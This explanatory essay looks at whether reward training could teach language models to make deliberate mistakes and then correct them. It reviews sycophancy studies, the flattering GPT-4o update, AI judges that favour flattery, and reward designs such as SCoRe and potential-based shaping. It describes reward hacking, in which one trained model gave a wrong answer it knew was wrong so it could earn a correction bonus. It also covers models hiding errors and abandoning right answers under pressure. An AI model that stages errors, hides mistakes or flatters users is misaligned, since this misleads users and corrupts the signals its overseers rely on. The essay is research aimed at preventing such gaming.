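Suppose c is 2.0, k is 0.5 and w is 0.3, so a corrected error scores −0.7. Before training with the general reward model, evaluators rejected about 53% of wrong answers. At that rate, an uncorrected error scores −1.07, so correcting the error is better. After training, they rejected about 30%, which raises the score for an uncorrected error to −0.60 and makes leaving it uncorrected the better choice.

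The recovery premium here is w − kc, which doesn't depend on q. Careless rating therefore doesn't change how a corrected error is rated relative to a correct answer, but it does lower the corrected error's rating relative to a hidden one. If raters noticed nothing, admitting a mistake would be rated higher than hiding it only if the premium were already positive. Training on their ratings would then be more likely to teach a model to hide its mistakes than to stage them.

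The calculation assumes that raters give a correct answer full credit, but people who can't check facts may not. If a rater is unsure whether Canberra is right, a visible correction could look like evidence that the model checked. That would raise w for some of these raters, although the hesitation could still lower the reply's rating more than the apparent checking raises it.

### Apologising for a right answer

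Raters who can't check facts may find a false correction as gracious as a genuine one. Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, the user says that this is false, and the model replies, "You're right, I'm so sorry! The capital is Sydney." *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls this kind of switch from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure "regressive sycophancy".

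Training could reward false corrections more easily than staged errors. Suppose a user objects to the correct answer "Canberra", and raters compare two next replies to that same conversation. One stands by "Canberra", and the other apologises and says "Sydney". The raters' choices directly determine which reply scores higher. The policy can make a false correction in response to the user's objection, without having planned a mistake in an earlier turn.

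Sharma and colleagues tested a related choice, between a reply that agreed with a user's misconception and one that corrected it, using 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred an explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

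This was a severe test, because the researchers used another preference model to pick each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers also weren't the users who held the misconception, so they had no belief of their own to protect. The experiment supports the claim that raters can reward a false concession when they can't check it. It doesn't measure how much an apology would add, because none of the replies apologised for an earlier answer.

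False corrections were very common in early chatbots. When Sharma and colleagues replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and switched to India. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) summarises results from Laban and co-authors, who found that a bare "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models.

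Newer models vary much more. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged 14 models with remarks ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false" and collected 32,340 replies. The questions asked for facts, explanations or advice, and about 96% of the factual answers were right before the challenge. The models kept their claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in only 1.5%. The share of claims dropped ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for DeepSeek LLM 7B, a small model from 2024. These rates cover all three kinds of question, so they don't measure false correction alone.

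Apologies were a poor guide to whether the model had changed its claim. About 33% of replies contained an apology. Of those, 59% kept the original claim, and the rest softened, dropped or replaced it. A rater who rewards apologies would therefore often reward politeness in replies that corrected nothing. The model apologised after 42.4% of strong challenges and 22.5% of mild ones.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) showed, using about 760,000 short exchanges across eleven models, that a change of answer can mean different things. The researchers compared each model's second answer after a challenge with its second answer when the challenge was deleted, to exclude changes that would have happened anyway. Six of the models also answered arithmetic problems with known answers.

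When a user asserted the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 51 percentage points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. It often did so by redoing the calculation. It showed numerical work in 15% of its replies when unchallenged and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges, and 85% to 94% of those reworked answers were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 16.5 points more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. When it showed no work in response to the same challenge, it switched answers 98% of the time. In one exchange, it correctly worked through 54 rounds of a calculation, then said it was recalculating, showed no new work and gave a wrong result.

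A hurried rater could see the two models as equally willing to learn from a user. Asking to see the work would separate them in many cases, and would also help the model somewhat. When Huang and Zhang placed a full and correct derivation in Sonnet 4.6's first answer, the model abandoned that answer only 4 to 6 points more often when challenged than when not challenged. When the first answer gave just the value and the verdict, the increase was 17 to 32 points. But the protection was not clear on a fresh set of problems.

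Small models seem particularly easy to talk out of a right answer. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two of them changed 41.8% and 43.1% of right answers to wrong ones under pressure, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers. A follow-up with eight models, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), found that the two rates became equal at around 7 to 8 billion parameters.

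If most answers start out right, changing right and wrong answers at the same rate still leaves the user with fewer right answers. If 960 of 1,000 answers are correct and a challenge changes 10% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, the user loses 96 right answers and gains 4.

A model can make a false correction even when no one has challenged its answer. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 models to revise their answers without new evidence. Revision raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 25.5 points, but it also turned 19.1% of the model's right answers into wrong ones. A rater who took every revision as a sign of care would credit the revisions that introduced errors as well as those that fixed them.

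These rates do not show that human ratings caused the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tracked other kinds of sycophancy during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some kinds increased, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training had probably contributed.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, partly because of what the model had learned from user ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

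The update's training combined several changes, including an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

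Positive signals from users also led OpenAI to release the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Its first post on the episode, quoted by Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

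This is good evidence that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can pass a preference for agreeable replies on to a widely used model, even when they are only one of several reward signals. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of these ratings, though, so they may have caused only part of the problem. It also didn't report that the model made more mistakes in order to apologise for them. If a thumbs-down usually marks something that went wrong, the same data would also penalise mistakes that users noticed. The episode makes false corrections a more realistic worry than staged errors, because a false correction is one way of agreeing with a user who objects.

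### Do automated raters share these preferences?

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their rewritten pairs to four reward models trained on a public collection of preference data, and to three general-purpose language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

The AI judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. On the reward scale, the AI judges favored flattery by between 1.1 and 1.7, while people showed no preference. The reward models chose flattery about as often as people did. On this evidence, a team that replaced its human raters with one of these AI judges could introduce a strong preference for flattery that its raters didn't have.

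The similar rate for reward models doesn't mean that they made the same choices as people. If people chose the flattering reply in one half of the pairs and a reward model chose it in the other half, both rates would be 50% and they would disagree every time. Bharadwaj and colleagues found substantial disagreement on flattery when they compared choices pair by pair. A reward model could therefore favor apologies as often as people do, on average, and still reward them in the wrong conversations.

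The reward models rewarded other features much more than people did. Their choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs that tested vague answers or needless jargon. Across the experiment's five features, people slightly tended to prefer the answer with less of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while reward models tended to score the answer with more of it higher (+0.36).

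The training data may explain part of this. When only one of two answers used jargon, the annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn such a pattern as a shortcut and apply it where people would not. It could learn to favor apologetic wording in the same way.

### "Wait" and "on second thought"

Some corrections also include phrases that suggest reflection, and these phrases influence AI judges. In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to choose between a better and a worse option. In one test, they inserted a short phrase between the options, such as "wait wait", "Let me think" or "However, on the second thought". A judge might read that Paris is the capital of France, then "wait wait", then that London is the capital of France.

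Accuracy on human preference datasets fell by 10 to 15 percentage points in the worst cases, while accuracy on factual questions usually fell by 2 to 9 points. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1, a model designed to reason before answering, dropped from 79% to 65% on the preference datasets. Ordinary language models generally changed their original choices less than reasoning models of similar size.

The wrong option always came second, however, so the test can't distinguish a preference for wrong answers from a preference for whatever follows the phrase. Earlier results in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* suggest that order matters a lot. Without any inserted phrase, DeepSeek-V3 picked the better reply on one dataset 93% of the time when that reply came second and 39% when it came first. Adding "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the options made DeepSeek judges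 choose the later one even more often. If the right option had come second, the same words might have improved the judges' accuracy.

In a genuine correction, the right answer comes second. A judge with this bias would therefore give more weight to "Canberra" than to "Sydney" in the Sydney reply, which might reduce the penalty for the mistake. In a false correction, the same bias would favour the error.

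In another test, Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the options and added a misleading comment after both. A bare endorsement of the wrong option, such as "Most experts agree B is correct," did the most harm. A fake reflection, written as if by someone who had first believed the right answer and then changed their mind, did less. On the preference datasets, reasoning models kept their original choice 60% of the time after a fake reflection and 40% after a bare endorsement. The researchers suggest that the self-checking in reflective text may weaken the misleading message.

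Words that express second thoughts can sway an AI judge, but in this test they were less persuasive than a claim that the answer was right. GPT-5 was among the most accurate and stable judges, which suggests that newer models are less swayed by such tricks. Neither test compared a corrected error with an answer that was right the first time, because the reflective words appeared between or after the options, not within a reply that corrected itself.

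## Whether training would teach a model to make mistakes on purpose

A preference for corrected errors changes a model only if the model learns to exploit it during training. No published experiment appears to test this with human ratings. But several teams have used reinforcement learning to teach models to correct themselves, mostly in mathematics and programming, where software can check each answer. Some used reward shaping, which adds reward for intermediate behaviour such as improving on a first attempt. In two of these projects, the added reward led models to make their first attempts worse.

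### A model that withheld the right answer

The clearest case comes from Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*. They wanted a model that could fix its own mistakes when answering questions about images. They took Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, and first trained it on 10,000 examples of a fixed format. Each reply contained a complete attempt, a marker, and a second complete attempt. In one test, they then rewarded the model like this:

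| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −0.25 |

The first two rows end with the same right answer, so this reward has a built-in recovery premium of 0.25. After about 200 training steps, the model was receiving this premium. Ding and colleagues print an example in which the ratio of line AB to line AC is 2:5, AC is 25 long, and the question asks for the length of AB. The model calculated that AB is 10, checked the ratio, and wrote that the correct answer was (B) 10, but then gave D as its final answer. After the marker, it repeated the calculation and answered B, which earned the full reward of 1.0 instead of the 0.75 it would have received for answering B both times.

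This is a staged error in the strict sense, because the reasoning shows that the model had the right answer before it gave the wrong one. Ding and colleagues describe the wrong answer as deliberate, but the model needn't have planned it. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned more reward, and a wrong answer followed by the right one earned more. The researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Training also became unstable, and the model's reasoning got worse overall.

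The same team tried a simpler reward of 1 for a right second answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a corrected mistake got the same reward as an answer that was right from the start. First and second answers stayed almost equally accurate throughout training, so the model learned neither to make mistakes on purpose nor to correct real ones. This suggests that if raters score corrected answers and right-first answers equally, training would not push a model towards mistakes.

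### When a staged error pays

The reward table shows how good a model must be at recovering before staging pays. Suppose the model knows the right answer. Let k be the chance that it keeps a right first answer, and f the chance that it fixes a wrong one. The average rewards are:

answering correctly first = 0.75k − 0.25(1 − k) = k − 0.25

staging an error = 1.0f + 0(1 − f) = f

Making a mistake on purpose has a higher expected reward than answering correctly first when f > k − 0.25, where f is the chance that the model fixes its error and k is the chance that it keeps a right answer. If the model always keeps its right answers, the break-even point is a 75% chance of fixing the error. If it spoils one right answer in ten, the break-even point falls to 65%, because answering correctly first is then riskier.

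Models rarely fix genuine errors that often. In three of the mathematics and programming experiments described below, trained models fixed about 15% to 32% of their wrong first answers. But a staged error is far easier to fix than a genuine one, because the model already has the answer. In the example with the two lines, it only had to repeat a short calculation. This reward therefore gives a model a reason to withhold answers it has already found, though not a reason to be bad at geometry. The incentive is strongest on easy questions, where the second answer is almost certain to be right.

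Training can also make models better at recovering. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a test with 191 unfinished tasks in which a model's request to an outside program had failed. A model trained with reinforcement learning fixed the request at its next step 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained version. Both versions started from the same failures, so the test doesn't show that the trained model makes more of them. Developers want this improvement, but if the reward also gives extra credit for recovery, the improvement brings the model closer to the point where making a mistake on purpose and fixing it earns more reward than being right the first time.

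Some models rarely recover from their mistakes. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model wrote programs in Dafny, a language whose software checks mathematically that a program does what it should. After a failure, the model saw the checker's messages and could try again. In one set of logged attempts, 242 of the 256 programs that passed did so the first time, so the model repaired only 14 of 558 failures, or 2.5%. Later attempts often contained no program. A model that recovers this seldom would rarely learn that the reward favoured recovery, even if it did.

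### Which answer earns the reward

Ding and colleagues attribute their reward to *SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025), but the reward published there has the opposite effect. Wan and colleagues also asked for a first solution, a reflection and a second solution. They gave 0.5 if the first solution was right. They then added 0.25 if the reflection kept a right answer, 0.5 if it fixed a wrong one and nothing if it failed to fix a wrong one, and subtracted 0.25 if it spoiled a right one.

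Ignoring small rewards for format and length, two right answers score 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so a staged error lowers the model's reward by 0.25. If the 0.5 for a correct first answer is given for a correct final answer instead, the result is the table that Ding and colleagues used, and a staged error raises the reward by 0.25. Either version could fairly be described as rewarding accuracy and useful reflection.

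Wan and colleagues report better accuracy and no staged errors, but one of their training samples looks like it contains one. The question gave angle 1 as 123 degrees and asked for angle 11. The model reasoned that the two angles were equal, answered 57, criticised its own reasoning, and then answered 123. Since 57 is 180 minus 123, the model may have confused equal angles with angles that add up to 180 degrees. The reward gave it no incentive to make the mistake on purpose, and a single sample isn't enough to show whether it did.

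A model could also pick up the habit by imitation, even if recovery earned no extra reward. Before reinforcement learning, Wan and colleagues trained their model to copy 10,000 examples, each with an initial answer, a reflection and the correct answer. About 70% of the initial answers were wrong, and the training loss included them as well as the corrections. A model trained this way could learn that a first answer is usually wrong.

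*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem. Its examples also contained failed solutions, which the model could read, but the model learned to produce only the last, correct solution and the checks in between.

### Why a much larger bonus did not have this effect

An earlier project offered a far bigger bonus for improvement. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called SCoRe at Google DeepMind. A model attempts a problem, receives an instruction saying that there might be an error, and attempts it again. Each attempt earns a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second attempt also earns a bonus:

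bonus = α(r₂ − r₁), with α = 10

Over both attempts, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 0 + 1 + 10 = 11, and two right answers earn 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. On these totals, a model that always kept its right answers would earn more by getting its first answer wrong on purpose if it could fix more than 2 in 11 (18%) of its errors.

The results show little sign that the model learned to make mistakes on purpose. On MATH, a set of competition problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, and second attempts reached 64.4%. On the programming test HumanEval, first attempts fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems out of 164, while second attempts rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. When the researchers removed the bonus, first-attempt accuracy on MATH was still 60.0%, but second-attempt accuracy was lower.

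The explanation is that the method trains each attempt only on its own reward. The first attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the bonus of 10 is never added to its reward. By the time the second attempt begins, r₁ is fixed, so the −10r₁ part of the bonus is the same for every second attempt the model could write. It cancels out, as the term f(h) does in ratings of next replies.

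The protection disappears if the first attempt gets credit for the second. Suppose it receives its own reward plus a fraction γ of the second attempt's reward and bonus. For a model that is sure to get the second attempt right, the first attempt then earns:

wrong, then right = γ(1 + α)

right, then right = 1 + γ

Staging a mistake earns more reward than answering correctly both times when γα is greater than 1. In the main experiments γ was 0, so staging could not earn more at any value of α. Kumar and colleagues also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, where staging would have earned 1.6 and answering correctly both times would have earned 1.8. With γ = 0.8 and the original α of 10, staging would have earned 8.8 and answering correctly both times would still have earned 1.8, but they report no run with those values.

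Ordinary training over two attempts taught the model to give the best first answer it could and then repeat it, so the researchers had to get it to correct itself at all. They began with a stage that kept first attempts close to those of the original model, using a KL penalty 10 times the usual size for mathematics and 25 times for programming. This stage was meant to get the model to change its answers, but it may also have made deliberate mistakes less likely.

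### Other models trained to try twice

The second project in which first attempts got worse was in programming. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025), models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters wrote a program and then revised it. The reward for each version, r₁ or r₂, was the share of tests it passed. The total was:

R = γr₁ + (r₂ − r₁) = r₂ − (1 − γ)r₁

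The rearranged form on the right shows that, for any given final program, a worse first program earns more reward whenever γ is below 1. With γ at 0, Cho and colleagues found that training widened the reward gap between the two programs, "often by deliberately decreasing" the first reward. With γ at 1, a worse first program no longer earned extra reward, but the model didn't learn to correct itself.

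They settled on γ = 0.5, which halves the premium. A failed program followed by a perfect one earns 1.0, while two perfect programs earn 0.5. The method also credits the first attempt with the total reward, so it lacks SCoRe's protection. Even so, the main model's first attempts were right 45.0% of the time, close to the 46.4% of a comparison model whose training changed only the second attempt.

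One reason may be that the model was poor at recovering. Of every 100 first programs, 55 failed, and the model fixed 11 of those, or 20%. It also broke about 4% of the programs that worked. The break-even point was therefore about 46%, far above the model's repair rate for ordinary errors. To gain from deliberate mistakes, the model would have had to happen upon errors it could reliably fix. One printed example shows such an error. The model gave a function the wrong name, so the tests could not run, and then corrected the name without changing the logic. This could easily have been unintentional, but a few deliberate errors of this sort would be hard to detect in average scores.

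Other training designs give no extra reward for correcting a mistake. Ma and colleagues trained one version with a reward of 1 if the last solution was right and −1 if it was wrong, however many attempts came before. Their models made fewer attempts on easier problems. A model that made mistakes on purpose would probably do the reverse, since easy problems are the safest to get wrong at first. In the other version, they scored every step separately and gave each wrong solution −1.

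*Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes a reward of 1 for a right answer on any attempt. A model with many attempts left can therefore experiment without losing reward, provided it recovers, but it gets no extra reward for being wrong first.

*MURPHY* (2025) passes reward back from a successful repair to the failed program before it, on the grounds that the failure produced useful error messages. In one version, a failed attempt gets the highest reward given to any attempt that followed it. If it gets nothing beyond that, its reward can match that of an immediate success but not exceed it. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) tried a bonus for improvement in a model that writes code to reproduce charts, but reports that scoring only the final attempt worked best.

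The choice of training examples can also favour recovery over being right the first time. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes a model that writes small programs for graphics chips. When an example contained several working versions, the developers kept it only if the last ran at least 1.2 times as fast as the first. That is easier when the first version is slow, so the filter favours such examples. But at this stage of training the model learns only from the final version in each example, which should stop it from copying the slow first versions.

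| Training run | Reward for right, then right | Reward for wrong, then right | Does the first attempt get credit for the second? | First attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, shaped reward | 0.75 | 1.0 | Yes | Staged errors after about 200 steps |
| Ding and colleagues, final answer only | 1 | 1 | Yes | About as accurate as second attempts |
| Wan and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.5 | Yes | One sample resembles a staged error |
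| Kumar and colleagues | 2 | 11 | No | Better in mathematics, slightly worse in programming |
| Cho and colleagues, γ = 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Got worse |
| Cho and colleagues, γ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes | No clear decline |
| Ma and colleagues, last solution only | 1 | 1 | Yes | Fewer attempts on easier problems |

Both clear failures combined a premium with credit for the first attempt. One other run had the same combination and showed no clear decline, so the two conditions seem to make deliberate mistakes possible without guaranteeing them. The models, tasks and algorithms also differed, and nobody has varied the premium and the credit separately in a single experiment.

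### From checked answers to human ratings

Human raters don't follow a reward table, but a reward model turns their choices into numbers that training treats in the same way. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how much a given premium could matter. Dividing the probability of a staged error by that of a right-first answer leaves:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap / β)

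Suppose a model starts with one staged error for every 1,000 right-first answers, and 57% of raters prefer the corrected error, a figure borrowed from the research on hotels and other services. The reward gap is then about 0.28. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a staged error by about 17, and staged errors make up 1.6% of answers. With β at 0.05, it multiplies the odds by about 280, and staged errors make up 22%.

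The table repeats the calculation for other preferences. The uncertainty range around the 57% is 52% to 62%, and 42% is the result when the largest customer study is included.

| Raters who prefer the corrected error | Reward gap | Staged errors, β = 0.1 | Staged errors, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | −0.32 | 0.004% | 0.0002% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 57% | 0.28 | 1.6% | 22% |
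| 62% | 0.49 | 12% | 95% |

These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, because the starting odds are invented and customers who rate their own hotel stay are a poor guide to raters comparing two replies. The formula also describes where training would end up if it ran to completion, and real training usually stops earlier. The table does show that, within the uncertainty of the customer research, staged errors could be almost absent or the normal way to answer, depending on β, which developers choose for other reasons. For comparison, SCoRe's usual β was 0.01, although its rewards were on a different scale.

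Training may teach a model to stage errors on some questions even if raters dislike recoveries on average, because the formula applies to each question separately. Suppose raters slightly prefer a recovery on one question in ten, such as harmless trivia, with a premium of 0.3. On all other questions the premium is −0.5. The average is −0.42, so a study that reported only the average would be reassuring. But with β at 0.1, training would make staged errors about 20 times as likely on the trivia questions while nearly eliminating them everywhere else. A policy can learn this only if the reward model distinguishes the two kinds of question.

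### How far the comparison holds

Disagreement among human raters doesn't by itself remove the incentive to make errors and then correct them. The reward in Ding and colleagues' test was automatic, and every corrected error earned exactly 0.25 more than an answer that was right the first time. Human raters disagree with each other and with themselves, but a 57% preference is already an average over raters who disagree, and training averages over many thousands of replies.

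Even a small premium could have a strong effect on training. The algorithms that Ding and colleagues and Wan and colleagues used score each reply against others to the same question, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If seven replies in a group of eight earn 0.75 and one with a staged error earns 1.0, the reply with the staged error scores about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. It would score the same if the premium were 0.01 instead of 0.25, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap.

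That calculation assumes that nothing else distinguishes the replies. In chat, the reward also varies with tone, length and content. If those differences had a standard deviation of 1.0, a premium of 0.28 would raise the reward for a staged error by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Training would take longer to teach the model to stage errors, and could easily teach it something with a higher reward first, such as a warmer tone.

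A more serious difference is that Ding and colleagues had taught their model to write two attempts in every reply, so errors followed by corrections were common from the start. Without that preparation, they were rare. When the researchers added "Wait" to a similar model's answers, at most 0.3% went from wrong to right, and the figure stayed below 1% when a prompt encouraged correction during training. Those were corrections of real errors, and corrections of staged errors would presumably be rarer still.

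The rarity of staged errors matters because training can only reinforce what the policy writes. Wan and colleagues sampled 1,024 replies per batch, eight to each of 128 questions. If one reply in 1,000 contained a staged error, a run with batches of that size would produce about one per batch, and around 200 in the time it took Ding and colleagues' model to change. If one in a million did, the run would produce one in about 1,000 batches, and the policy might never earn the premium.

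Chat models get some practice at recovering in front of the user, since people often object to their answers and the models often apologise. But these exchanges span several turns, and most chat training treats each turn separately, so a later apology doesn't raise the first turn's reward, just as a later correction doesn't raise the first attempt's reward in SCoRe. The Sydney reply contains both the error and the correction and gets a single score, so rewarding the apology also reinforces the mistake before it. Staged errors are therefore most plausible within one reply, or in training that adds up rewards over a whole conversation.

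When Han and colleagues tripled the weight of users' heart reactions in training, the gain in hearts nearly tripled too. The larger weight gave the policy more reason to do what users responded to. But their reward model scored only the latest reply, so a heart for a correction would not have rewarded the mistake in an earlier turn.

Neither Han and colleagues nor OpenAI, after its flattering GPT-4o update, reported staged errors, but they weren't looking for them. Both cases make it more plausible that a model would learn to exploit a preference for graceful recovery if users had one, but they don't show that users do.

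If such a preference got into a reward model, it might not be easy to remove. After training their counselling chatbot, Baldo and colleagues listed the bad habits it had learned to exploit and built new comparisons to correct them. Each comparison paired a high-scoring reply with none of these habits with a reply to the same prompt that showed at least one. They retrained the reward model on these pairs and repeated the chatbot's training. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons, but the chatbot found mostly different flaws to exploit. As before, its reward kept rising after its score on an independent test had started to fall.

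## How to reward honest correction without paying for the mistake

Developers can reward a model for correcting its mistakes, but if the reward is too large, the model may learn to make mistakes it can then correct, as happened in Ding and colleagues' test with image questions. Penalizing admitted mistakes too heavily may teach it to hide them.

### What the reward has to satisfy

The table gives illustrative rewards for four replies to the question about Australia's capital.

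| Reply | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right first | "Canberra." | 1.0 |
| Corrected error | "Sydney. Sorry, that's wrong. It's Canberra." | 0.6 |
| Openly uncorrected error | "Sydney. No, that's wrong, but I don't know the right answer." | 0.2 |
| Hidden error | "Sydney." | 1.0 if the rater misses it, −L if the rater catches it |

A hidden error earns the full 1.0 when the rater misses it, because the rater takes it for a right answer. If q is the chance that the rater catches it, its average reward is

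(1 − q) × 1.0 − qL = 1 − q(1 + L)

A sound reward keeps the replies in this order:

right first > corrected > openly uncorrected > 1 − q(1 + L)

Rewarding an answer that is right the first time more than a corrected one removes the incentive to make an error on purpose and then fix it. Rewarding a corrected error more than one that is merely admitted encourages the model to look for the right answer. Rewarding an admission more than a hidden error is rewarded on average encourages the model to disclose errors even when it can't fix them.

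Whether the order holds depends heavily on q. With L at 1, a hidden error earns 1 − 2q. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, q fell from about 53% to 30% during training. At 53%, a hidden error earns −0.06 and the order holds. At 30%, it earns 0.40, which is more than the model gets for admitting an error it can't fix. Below 20%, hiding an error also earns more than correcting it.

The gap in reward between a right-first answer and a hidden error is q(1 + L), and the rewards for the other two replies have to fall within it. At q = 0.3 and L = 1 the gap is 0.6, but at q = 0.05 it is only 0.1. Lowering the reward for corrected errors to guard against staging brings it closer to the reward for hiding them. Raising L widens the gap, but at q = 0.05 the rewards in the table would need an L above 15. Raters sometimes mark right answers as wrong, and a penalty that large would punish those answers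 heavily. Better checking avoids this problem by raising q instead.

### Charging for the error

A version of this problem appeared in reinforcement learning in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. A bonus for repairing mistakes has the same flaw if the mistakes themselves are not penalised. Klassen (2016) uses the bicycle example to introduce the standard remedy in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

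The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The developer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and adds this reward whenever the model moves from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount on later rewards. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares the potential to the shape of a landscape. Going uphill earns a reward and going downhill takes one away, so a learner that returns to where it started has gained nothing.

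Take a conversation in which the model answers twice. Let γ be 1, and let Φ be −1 when the latest answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, including at the start and after the conversation has ended. The added rewards are then:

| Answers | After the first answer | After the second answer | At the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, wrong | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
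| Right, wrong | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The reward for repairing a wrong first answer exactly cancels the penalty for giving it, even with discounting. With γ at 0.9, the penalty is 0.9, and the reward for the repair is 1.0 one step later, which is worth 0.9 at the time of the error.

The guarantee depends on giving the refund even when a conversation ends on a wrong answer. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, in tasks that end, the final potential must not depend on what the learner did, and that this is usually ensured by setting it to zero. Without the refund, the added rewards would penalise wrong final answers. The developer may want that penalty, but it belongs in the main reward.

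SCoRe adds a bonus of 10 for improving on the first attempt but has no matching penalty for getting that attempt wrong, so a corrected error scores 11 and two right answers score only 2. If the method also added 10 for a right first attempt, two right answers would score 12 and a corrected error would still score 11.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which policy is best, and that any other added reward may change it unless the developer knows more about the task. Capping the bonus doesn't restore the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone prevents a learner from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which route it takes. A single repair bonus per conversation would stop endless rounds of mistakes and apologies, but it would still reward a model for staging one error.

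The guarantee means that shaping preserves whatever the main reward already favours, so if that reward comes from raters who prefer corrected errors, the shaped reward will favour them too. If the main reward is 1 for a right final answer, a corrected error and an answer that was right the first time both get 1. A developer who wants the corrected error to get the 0.6 in the table of four replies has to subtract 0.4 for the wrong first answer in the main reward.

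Shaping may also have no effect. Many methods train on one total reward for the whole reply, and the added rewards cancel in that total. They matter only if training credits each step separately. A developer who does that could subtract 1 for a wrong first answer, add 1 for a repair and leave out the refund. Training would then push each answer in the right direction, though the theorem would no longer cover the result.

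### Training only the second attempt

Ding and colleagues solved their own problem differently. They kept the reward that had produced staged errors but changed which words it could affect.

In the first stage, training treats the first attempt as fixed context, like part of the question, and adjusts the model only on its second attempt. After a wrong first attempt, a right second attempt earns 1.0 and a wrong one 0. After a right first attempt, they earn 0.75 and −0.25. Either way, the model gains 1.0 by getting the second attempt right. The extra 0.25 for a corrected error depends only on the first attempt, which the reward no longer trains, so this premium is harmless. However, both attempts come from the same model, so training on the second could still change the first. The researchers added a KL penalty on first attempts to limit this.

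In the next stage, they also train on the first attempt, but only in replies where both attempts were right or both were wrong. They leave it out of the other replies because the high reward for going from wrong to right would reinforce the wrong first answer, and the low reward for going from right to wrong would discourage the right one. The first attempts they do train on therefore get a reward of 0.75 if right and 0 if wrong.

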